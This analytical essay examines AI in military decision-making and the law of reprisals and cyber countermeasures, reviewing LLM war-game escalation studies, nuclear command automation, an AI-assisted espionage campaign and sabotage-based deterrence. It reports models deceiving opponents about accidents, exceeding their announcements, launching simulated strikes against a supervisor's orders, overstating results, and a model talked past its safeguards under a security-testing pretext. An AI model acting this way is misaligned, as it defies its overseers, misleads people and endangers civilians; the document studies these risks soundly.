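*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of eight imaginary countries, all played by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Each game began in peace, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each starting point and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

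Four of the models had training meant to make them safe for public use. Of these, GPT-3.5 escalated most, and its average daily escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in the peaceful version. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had no safety training and used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

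GPT-3.5's average escalation score was similar whether the game began peacefully (21 points), with an invasion (22) or with a cyberattack (18). Most of its escalation was therefore not retaliation for the opening attack, and a tit-for-tat player would have behaved quite differently.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can control this behaviour without technical skill. They repeated the peaceful version with one small model, Mistral 7B, running each setting ten times. When they asked the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear strikes, already rare, stopped. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such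 models in national security are premature. But some escalation remained under every setting, and they concede that results from one model may not carry over to others.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The researchers reported that the simulated players agreed with the humans on about half of 21 possible actions, and that the differences on the rest depended on the model. Aggressiveness also depended on whether they asked a model to write out a discussion among the players or only to state the team's actions. Later papers tend to cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than people, though its results were mixed.

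### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

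At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and two copies of it played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2.

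Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier entered models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they lost heavily by doing so. A government that bought one of these models as an adviser would also get its tendency to retaliate or to keep cooperating, perhaps without knowing which.

### One model, three results

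Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none and could not retaliate, and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Touchent tested three situations (losing badly, even and winning easily) in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

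When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning easily, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched at least 83 percent of the time in every language and situation.

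*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It varies the country and wording of 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models had to recommend either no escalation or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) to 23 percent (GLM, also Chinese). Nearly all of these recommended threats, not strikes.

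The leader's country had the largest effect on the rate of nuclear threats and strikes. Across all models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. For three models, the rate rose significantly, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments, with very different results:

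| Study | The decision | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | one of 30 actions on each turn of a long contest | tactical weapons in 64% of games; all-out war never by choice |
| Touchent | one move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and situation |
| Jensen and colleagues | one of five recommendations in a written scenario | under 2% of answers |

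The design of the experiment evidently affects the results at least as much as the model does. None of these rates can be used to estimate what GPT-5.2 would advise in a real crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also asked the models arms control questions that allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions. The original format had therefore ruled out reciprocity, which is how governments usually approach such agreements.

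### What the games can and cannot tell a government

A fair objection is that the games reward dramatic moves. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss. The game has no equivalent of the 3 points that each player earns for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is poor evidence on whether retaliation can uphold a rule that benefits both sides. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and used a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

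Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to act like Cold War leaders. Each model played both sides, and the models behaved very differently in the same setting, so the setting did not determine the results, though it could still have pushed all three models towards nuclear threats. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that the effect of deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios that contained them.

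The models in these experiments are not military systems, and companies have since released newer ones. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, but they expect military users to give a model goals and historical background, as their experiments did. Jensen and colleagues say that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own tests.

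The objection about wording is the most serious, and researchers draw opposite lessons from it. Elbaum and Panter think that if fifty extra words can change a model's behaviour, its users can control it. Rivera and colleagues think that unpredictable escalation makes safeguards hard to design. Later experiments favour the more cautious view. Touchent's seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. In a real crisis, officials would probably mention deadlines and the country's survival without meaning to influence the model's answer.

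### Where automation breaks the conditions for a reprisal

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice did not decide whether a nuclear reprisal could ever be lawful. It said only that any right of reprisal would be subject to proportionality. The other customary conditions for reprisals would also be hard for an automated system to meet, whether it launched nuclear missiles or a forbidden autonomous weapon.

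Before a reprisal, a state must inquire into the facts. Perimeter's sensors could show that a nuclear weapon had exploded, but not who had fired it or whether the launch was a mistake. Payne's models sometimes made the other side's inquiry harder. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the enemy might see it as unpredictable and that it could exploit this. Claude planned to use one of its accidents as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. The Allied commander at Anzio, by contrast, told the Germans about his accident with gas.

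A reprisal must also respond to a breach that has already happened. In the game run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack on a rival that had merely acquired nuclear weapons, to "neutralize their nuclear threat".

Even if a publicly announced automated system counts as a standing warning, as its supporters could argue, the warning is useful only if the enemy can rely on it. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases.

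The decision to take a reprisal must come from the highest level of government, but Perimeter gave it to duty officers. Software may also act outside the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. If a model only recommends a response, a minister still decides, but may approve the recommendation with little thought. For 24 percent of the crisis prompts in Jensen and colleagues' study, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and not on others. A minister who saw only one of those answers could hardly present it as a judgment of proportionality.

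A reprisal must stop once the enemy complies with the law. Perimeter could not have met this condition, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch and the system would have acted only when no leaders were left to receive an offer to comply.

The survey by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that an automated threat is more credible because the government appears unable to reconsider. But the law of reprisals requires the government to consider the facts before it acts, and again when the enemy changes its conduct. Automation therefore strengthens the deterrent while making it harder to meet the conditions that separate a reprisal from a war crime.

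### Pledges to keep people in control

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024.

These are political statements, not treaty obligations. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there are no agreed definitions or rules and no way to hold governments to their commitments. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. In Rome in July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts called on governments to act.

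Meanwhile, armed forces are adding AI to the systems that inform the decision to launch. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernizing its nuclear command and communications, and that AI could change how those systems process, verify and present warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards to account for AI. A leader could keep the pledge and still launch because of a software error, much as Petrov's superiors might have done if he had passed on the alarm.

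Kimball proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment to effective human control, and technical talks on "firebreaks", which automatically block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Software that can only hold back a response does not conflict with the conditions for reprisals, and it would help in a false alarm. However, an enemy might hope to trigger the block, or a government might refuse to install it for fear that an enemy could.

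A pledge that a human must decide whether to retaliate would permit Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, because an officer in a bunker makes the final choice. A useful pledge would also have to specify who may decide and require evidence of the attack from a source other than the software recommending the response.

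## Cyber attacks and AI: countermeasures, reprisals and sabotage

Most cyber attacks happen between countries that are not at war, so the law of belligerent reprisal covers few of them. In peacetime, a government that wants to answer a cyber attack with an otherwise unlawful act has to rely on the law of countermeasures or, for the gravest attacks, on self-defence. It may also have trouble identifying the attacker.

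### Which law applies when

The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Its 154 rules bind nobody, and where the experts disagreed they recorded the competing views. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, sets out a state's options. (Schmitt directed the Tallinn project.)

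| Response | When a state may use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | at any time | it must break no obligation |
| Countermeasure | after another state's breach | no force; only against the responsible state |
| Plea of necessity | when a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest, even if nobody knows the attacker | it must be the only way to protect that interest, and must not put another state in similar peril |
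| Self-defence | when an armed attack is under way or imminent | force must be necessary and proportionate |
| Belligerent reprisal | in a war between states, after a breach of IHL | the conditions described earlier |

The United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an "armed attack". Lawyers judge whether a cyber operation qualifies by its scale and effects. One that causes significant physical damage or injury does, but states have not settled whether one that causes severe economic harm without physical damage does. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, adds that force must be a last resort, so a victim that can stop the attack by repairing the flaw that let the attacker in may not use force. O'Meara also doubts that a self-replicating program could be a lawful means of defence, because it may spread far beyond the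 attacker.

Retorsion is often the easiest choice. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 American election, the United States expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, without having to show that Russia had broken any obligation.

Countermeasures must meet stricter conditions, set out in Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's text on state responsibility. A countermeasure may aim to make the responsible state stop its breach and pay for the damage, whereas a belligerent reprisal may not seek payment. It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or the legal protection of diplomats and embassies, or breach the bans on reprisals in humanitarian law.

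Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", but not necessarily equal to it. In the aviation dispute of 1978, France had refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by stopping all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this stronger response because an important principle was at stake as well as money. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a countermeasure in a case about a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned the project, but the court found Czechoslovakia's response, diverting the river, disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

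According to the Commission, a party may not suspend a treaty obligation as a countermeasure if the treaty says that the obligation may not be suspended under any circumstances. A cyber agreement that protected hospitals in those words would therefore forbid a response in kind in peacetime as well as in war.

Rule 108 of the *Tallinn Manual* applies the bans in the 1949 Geneva Conventions to cyber reprisals and subjects any others to the customary conditions. Rule 109 adds the wider bans of Additional Protocol I for the states that have joined it. The manual's experts, like the ICRC, held that the legal concept of reprisal does not exist in civil wars. They also accepted that a state may answer a bombing with a cyber attack, or a cyber attack with a bombing.

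### Demands and proof

Before taking a countermeasure, an injured state must call on the other state to comply. It must also announce its decision and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer when it has to act urgently, because a state that expects its assets to be frozen can quickly move them out of foreign banks. The injured state must still make the initial demand.

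Governments disagree about whether a state must demand that a cyber attack stop before taking countermeasures. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, counts at least five that would waive the demand in urgent cases: the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. The argument for waiving it is that a demand might reveal what the victim can detect, or give the attacker time to hide. Dias replies that the rule is easy to satisfy, since a demand needs no special form and an earlier public condemnation of the same conduct may be enough. In an urgent case, the victim may act as soon as it has made the demand. Dias has the better argument, because a state that makes no demand at all gives an innocent government no chance to deny the charge.

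A state that misidentifies its attacker may still be acting lawfully in self-defence if its mistake was reasonable. A state taking countermeasures, however, acts at its own risk and is responsible if it is wrong, according to the International Law Commission and most of the Tallinn experts. Schmitt explains that failing to answer an armed attack can be so harmful that the law tolerates honest error, whereas lesser injuries do not justify making an innocent state bear that risk. Germany's attacks after the misunderstanding at Naulila would fail the test for countermeasures, even if its officers sincerely believed in their grievance.

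A victim that identifies the hackers must still connect them to a state. A state is responsible for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for private hackers if it instructed them or controlled the specific operation. Giving them money or malicious software is not enough, though that may be a separate breach of international law.

In 2022 two criminal groups based in Russia paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and cut doctors off from patient records. The government refused to pay the $25 million they demanded. Costa Rica could take countermeasures only if a state was responsible. According to Schmitt, a government that knows of serious attacks from its territory must do what it reasonably can to end them. If it could act but chooses not to, the victim state may take countermeasures against it, which may include disabling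 the criminals' computers. A government that tries to end the attacks but fails has broken no rule.

Companies have no such rights. When North Korea attacked Sony in 2014, the United States could have taken countermeasures, but Sony could not. In its *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, asks governments to keep rejecting private "hack back" and to show restraint themselves.

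### Helping another state to retaliate

Costa Rica needed technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. Small countries in its position might want a stronger state to retaliate for them. In May 2019 President Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyber attacks in 2007, argued that uninjured states should be allowed to take countermeasures in support of a victim. France's armed forces ministry rejected the idea within months. Schmitt and Watts (2021) quote its statement that "Collective counter-measures are not authorised".

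In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue found that eleven states had taken positions on these countermeasures by February 2025. Six clearly support some form of countermeasure by uninjured states: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Delerue warns that governments often confuse two claims. The first is that any state may respond to a breach of an obligation owed to the whole world, such as the ban on aggression. The second is that a victim may ask another state to respond to a breach of any obligation. Debate about Ukraine has mostly concerned the first claim, and debate about cyber attacks the second.

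Supporters of collective countermeasures point out that international law already allows a state to ask other states for armed help in self-defence. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) add that if outsiders may help only against an armed attack, victims have a reason to describe lesser incidents as armed attacks. But collective countermeasures would also lead more states to act on the same mistake. If a victim blames the wrong state and five others act on its word, the innocent state faces six unlawful responses and may answer all of them.

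Dias concludes that uninjured states do not yet have a right to retaliate, although support is growing for letting them take countermeasures against the gravest breaches. Uninjured states may still help a victim take its own countermeasures if their help breaks no other rule. This gives a weak state much of what it needs, while only the victim's government is answerable for the accusation.

### What states have promised at the United Nations

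In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments agreed on eleven voluntary peacetime norms. Under these norms, states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone, and report software flaws responsibly. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

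A later group broke down in 2017 over whether to spell out how self-defence, countermeasures and IHL apply. Cuba objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise unilateral punishment. Supporters thought hackers would act with impunity if victims had no recognised way to respond. The two sides still disagree. In July 2025 the UN working group that had taken over the subject ended after five years and handed over to a permanent Global Mechanism, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. It reports that by early 2026 seventeen NATO members had published national positions on the law and five had published none, either on their own or through the European Union.

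A breach of a voluntary norm does not in itself justify a countermeasure, since the norm creates no legal obligation. The victim state has to show that the same act also broke a binding rule, such as the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. The Tallinn experts thought that causing physical damage in another country generally violates sovereignty and that spying alone does not, but they could not agree on much of what falls in between.

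### Stuxnet and what followed

The longest public record of cyber retaliation involves the United States, Israel and Iran. Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has admitted this.

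Some of the Tallinn experts considered the damage serious enough to count as an armed attack, but Iran played it down and did not publicly invoke self-defence.

In April 2012 a program erased data at Iran's oil ministry. In August another program, Shamoon, wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. From September, floods of traffic repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with attacking 46 companies, most of them financial, on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

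The group that claimed responsibility for the bank attacks said it was protesting against an American video insulting the Prophet Muhammad. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the first attacks took place in December 2011, according to the indictment, months before the video appeared. A US National Security Agency (NSA) briefing note from April 2013, which *The Intercept* published two years later, provides better evidence. According to the note, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme, and that senior Iranian officials knew of them. The agency was more careful about the Aramco attack, observing that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry and had shown that it could learn from others.

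The public evidence that Iran attacked the banks in retaliation is fairly good, though it comes from one side and the intercepts remain secret. The evidence on Aramco shows that the attack imitated an earlier one, but does not establish the motive. Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia had anything to do with Stuxnet or the attack on Iran's oil ministry. If Iran was punishing a friend of its enemies, the attack could not have been a countermeasure, because a countermeasure may be aimed only at the state responsible for the wrongful act.

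Later operations followed no steady exchange:

| Date | Operation | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | US Cyber Command disabled an Iranian database used to plan attacks on oil tankers | Iran had shot down an American drone, and President Trump had called off air strikes |
| November 2023 | Iranian-linked hackers defaced control equipment at American water utilities | the equipment was made in Israel, which was at war in Gaza |
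| February 2024 | the United States disrupted an Iranian ship suspected of helping the Houthis find targets | a militia drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan |
| June 2025 | American operators interfered with Iranian air defences | to protect the aircraft bombing Iran's nuclear sites |
| March 2026 | a group calling itself Handala attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment | revenge for a strike on a school in Minab, according to the group |

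In 2019 and 2024 the United States used cyber operations to respond to physical attacks, apparently because this was less dangerous than bombing. This supports the view that cyber retaliation can help prevent escalation. But nobody can show that either operation changed Iran's behaviour, and neither government has publicly justified these acts as countermeasures, with a demand, an offer to negotiate and a promise to stop.

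The attack on Stryker took place during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, so the law of reprisals could apply to it. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I, so its ban on reprisals against civilian objects does not bind them. A plea of reprisal would still fail, because a lawful reprisal requires a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Security researchers link Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry, but Iran does not acknowledge the tie, and an unacknowledged group can provide neither.

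### How often cyber attacks provoke a reply

For a 2014 study in the *Journal of Peace Research*, political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected public reports of cyber conflict between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 111 incidents, grouped into 45 disputes, among only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. Most of the incidents did little damage. In a larger count for the Cato Institute in 2019, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim carried out its own cyber operation against the attacker within a year, and these replies were mostly mild.

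Morrow found much faster responses to violations of the laws of war, usually within days. But the comparison is loose, because Morrow studied countries already at war with each other. The cyber figures could also be wrong in either direction. Governments hide many of their operations, so some retaliation is missing from the data. But rivals also hack each other all the time, so an operation eleven months after another may be unrelated.

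Experiments avoid the problem of hidden motives, though they measure opinions instead of decisions. In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that did similar damage. Respondents were markedly less willing to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider took this as evidence of a firebreak, meaning that people treat cyber attacks as a separate and less serious category.

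War games suggest that this restraint has limits. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, described in *International Organization* (2023). Players who feared that their own nuclear command systems were open to attack did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though this vulnerability led some to delegate or automate their launch decisions. Players who trusted their ability to hack the enemy's systems were more inclined to attack its nuclear forces. If the result carries over to real governments, AI tools that make officials confident in their own cyberattacks may be more dangerous than tools that make them worry about the enemy's.

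### What AI changes

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign it had detected in September. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, which China denied. The group had used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Its operators got Claude to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical details needed to check its account.

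Models have since become more capable. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all.

The 2025 campaign would have given its victims few legal grounds for retaliation, because spying does not in itself break international law. But the campaign shows how AI could strain the law of countermeasures.

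Speed is the most obvious problem. Diplomats work in hours or days, and an attack run by software can spread through a network before anyone has drafted a demand. The exception that lets states skip the demand in urgent cases could become the rule, as it might for reprisals with autonomous weapons. Urgency is a good reason to automate some responses but not others. A government needs no legal excuse to block an intruder on its own networks, so it can safely leave that to software. But a program that strikes back at the source of an attack may hit hijacked computers at a hospital in a third country. The state that installed the program would be responsible, because a countermeasure does not excuse violating a third state's rights.

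AI could make attribution harder or easier. Investigators have relied partly on habits, such as a group's working hours, favourite tools and language, but hackers already fake these. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. If many groups use the same few models, their methods will probably look more alike. Yet Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service. A company's records may provide evidence that governments once lacked, although a state that runs a model on its own computers leaves no such records.

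An AI agent can also exceed its task or misreport its results. Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its results to the attackers, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. If a military agent strayed into a power company's network, its own government might not know. A state is responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their orders, so it would presumably be responsible for their software too. The victim would mistake the accident for a deliberate defection, and a strict tit-for-tat response would start the alternating retaliation described earlier.

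The growing scale of cyber operations may be the most important reason for caution in applying past evidence of restraint to AI. The studies by Valeriano and his colleagues cover a period when serious operations needed scarce experts. If AI reduces that need, governments will face more incidents, and the number of retaliatory acts will rise even if they retaliate against the same share as before.

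### Holding back a discovery

AI models also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects communications. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

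The companies did not make this restraint conditional on Chinese laboratories doing the same, and they did not threaten to publish if a rival did. Bush's nuclear cuts of 1991 were similarly unconditional, and in both cases the side that held back had its own reasons. For the companies, publishing an attack on codes that everyone uses would expose their own customers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. The companies had told the American government about the weaknesses, and restricting access to a finding does not stop an intelligence agency that already knows about it from using it.

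### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a harsher way to restrain AI development. They expect that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, so rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyber attacks on its computers and ending, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They argue that if every government knows this, none will try to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

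The policy researchers Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford replied that the threat probably would not work, because a government may not know how close its rival is and may not be able to stop a project that has spread across many sites. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that a government could miss a real breakthrough and act too late, or attack over one that had not happened. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, doubted the nuclear comparison, because sabotage delays a project but does not threaten to destroy the country. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge. They argued that spies can watch the buildings, electricity supply and staff that large projects need, and that an uncertain threat can still discourage a reckless gamble.

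Stuxnet is the closest precedent, and it supports the critics' view. It delayed Iran's enrichment programme, but over the next few years Iran installed far more centrifuges than it had lost.

The proposal also has a legal problem, because no general rule of international law forbids a state to train a powerful AI model. A countermeasure, like a reprisal, is lawful only in response to a breach that has already happened. A state that damaged a rival's data centre to prevent a future danger would therefore commit the first breach, and the rival could take countermeasures. Self-defence would require an imminent armed attack, and a training run is not one. The plea of necessity is the sabotaging state's best argument because it allows action before harm occurs. But the peril must be imminent, sabotage must be the only way to avert it, and the rival's essential interests must not suffer comparable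 harm. Even announcing the threat may be unlawful if it includes bombing, since the UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it.

Supporters could reply that a lawyer's advice would not deter a government that feared for its survival. That is probably true, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are largely predicting what states will do. But tit-for-tat punishes a defection that both players can recognise, whereas under their proposal each side would decide for itself when the other's research had become too successful.

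If states agreed by treaty to limit the size of training runs and accept inspections, exceeding the limit would be a breach. The other parties could then demand compliance and take reversible countermeasures, such as suspending promised chip deliveries. Destroying the data centre would still go too far, because the International Law Commission regards irreparable damage as closer to punishment than to a countermeasure.

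Sabotage before a breach has been proposed against hackers as well as advanced AI. In October 2025 the Dutch defence ministry published a strategy that, as quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), refers to "preemptively eliminating hacker groups before they can launch attacks". If a group has already attacked and its host government refuses to act, a Dutch operation against it could be a lawful countermeasure. If the group has done nothing yet, the Netherlands would need to plead necessity or show that an armed attack was imminent.

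### A blackout in peacetime

Suppose that countries A and B are at peace, and an AI agent run by A's military intelligence service cuts power to a region of B for two days. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in December 2015, when Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, though Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict.

If the blackout destroys equipment or kills hospital patients, B can argue that it has suffered an armed attack. Force would be lawful only if it were needed to end the attack or prevent an imminent further one. If B's engineers have restored the power and cut off the attacker's access, force is probably not needed.

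If the blackout does little lasting damage, countermeasures are the more likely remedy. B needs good evidence that A's service ran the agent, since an honest mistake would not excuse B. B should publicly demand that A stop and pay compensation. It could then freeze A's assets or disable the computers that directed the attack. B may still take countermeasures after the blackout ends, because it may also use them to obtain reparation.

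B will find it harder to justify a blackout of its own. Cutting power to A's hospitals and homes could amount to a use of force and violate human rights, and the law of countermeasures forbids both. Literal tit-for-tat is therefore mostly unavailable to B, even after a proven breach.

If a criminal gang ran the agent from A's territory, B must show that A controlled the operation, or knew of it and failed to do what it could to stop it. If the gang had merely downloaded a model that A's government had released, releasing the model would hardly make A responsible.

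### The same blackout in wartime

If A and B are already at war, B has no right of reprisal unless A has broken a rule. If the power station supplied B's army, the attack may have been lawful.

If the power station served only civilians, A has committed a breach. But if B has joined Additional Protocol I without a reservation like Britain's, Rule 109 forbids B from attacking A's civilian grid in reprisal, no matter how many warnings it has given.

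If B is outside the Protocol, the answer may be different. The Tallinn experts considered such a state, whose enemy keeps bombing its military hospitals. After repeated demands that the bombing stop, its prime minister approves a cyber attack on a power station that serves only civilians, with strict orders to end the attack as soon as the bombing stops. The experts thought this reprisal would be lawful. By the same reasoning, B could cut A's civilian power in response to the attack on its own. The ruling in *Kupreškić* would forbid this if civilians were the real target. Dinstein's distinction would allow B to disable the equipment only if no civilians were hurt, which is hard to guarantee when it powers homes and clinics.

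If B used an AI agent for the reprisal, the earlier objections to automated retaliation would apply. The prime minister would have to approve this particular operation, and B would have to be able to call the agent off if A complied. The agent must also not spread to neutral countries' networks.

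## Autonomous weapons and the text under negotiation in Geneva

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so an army that responds to them by using its own against enemy tanks is not carrying out a reprisal. The law of reprisals matters only when the response would break a rule, for example by attacking civilians or by using drones that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons would add new rules, and its drafters would have to decide for each one whether a state may break it if an enemy has broken it first.

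### The copied drones of 2024

In early September 2024, videos on social media showed a Ukrainian drone pouring burning thermite over a line of trees where Russian troops were reportedly hiding. Thermite is a mixture of aluminium powder and iron oxide that burns at more than 2,200 degrees Celsius. About a week later, a video on Telegram showed Russian troops fitting thermite to a drone and sending it towards Ukrainian positions. Kevin Coble and Alex Hernandez, two US Army lawyers, describe the episode in the Lieber Institute's *Dragon Drones and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The episode shows how quickly an army can answer a new use of drones in kind, though as far as anyone knows these drones were not autonomous weapons.

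Neither side needed a legal excuse to use the drones. Russia and Ukraine have both accepted the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which forbids dropping them from the air on military targets among concentrations of civilians but allows an army to burn woodland that hides enemy troops. Coble and Hernandez conclude that the drones are not unlawful in themselves, though a particular attack with them could be.

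The Russian reply came a week later, which fits Morrow's finding that violations of the laws of war usually draw a matching violation within days. If thermite drones had been illegal, the reply would probably have been illegal too, because a week left so little time for an inquiry and a warning.

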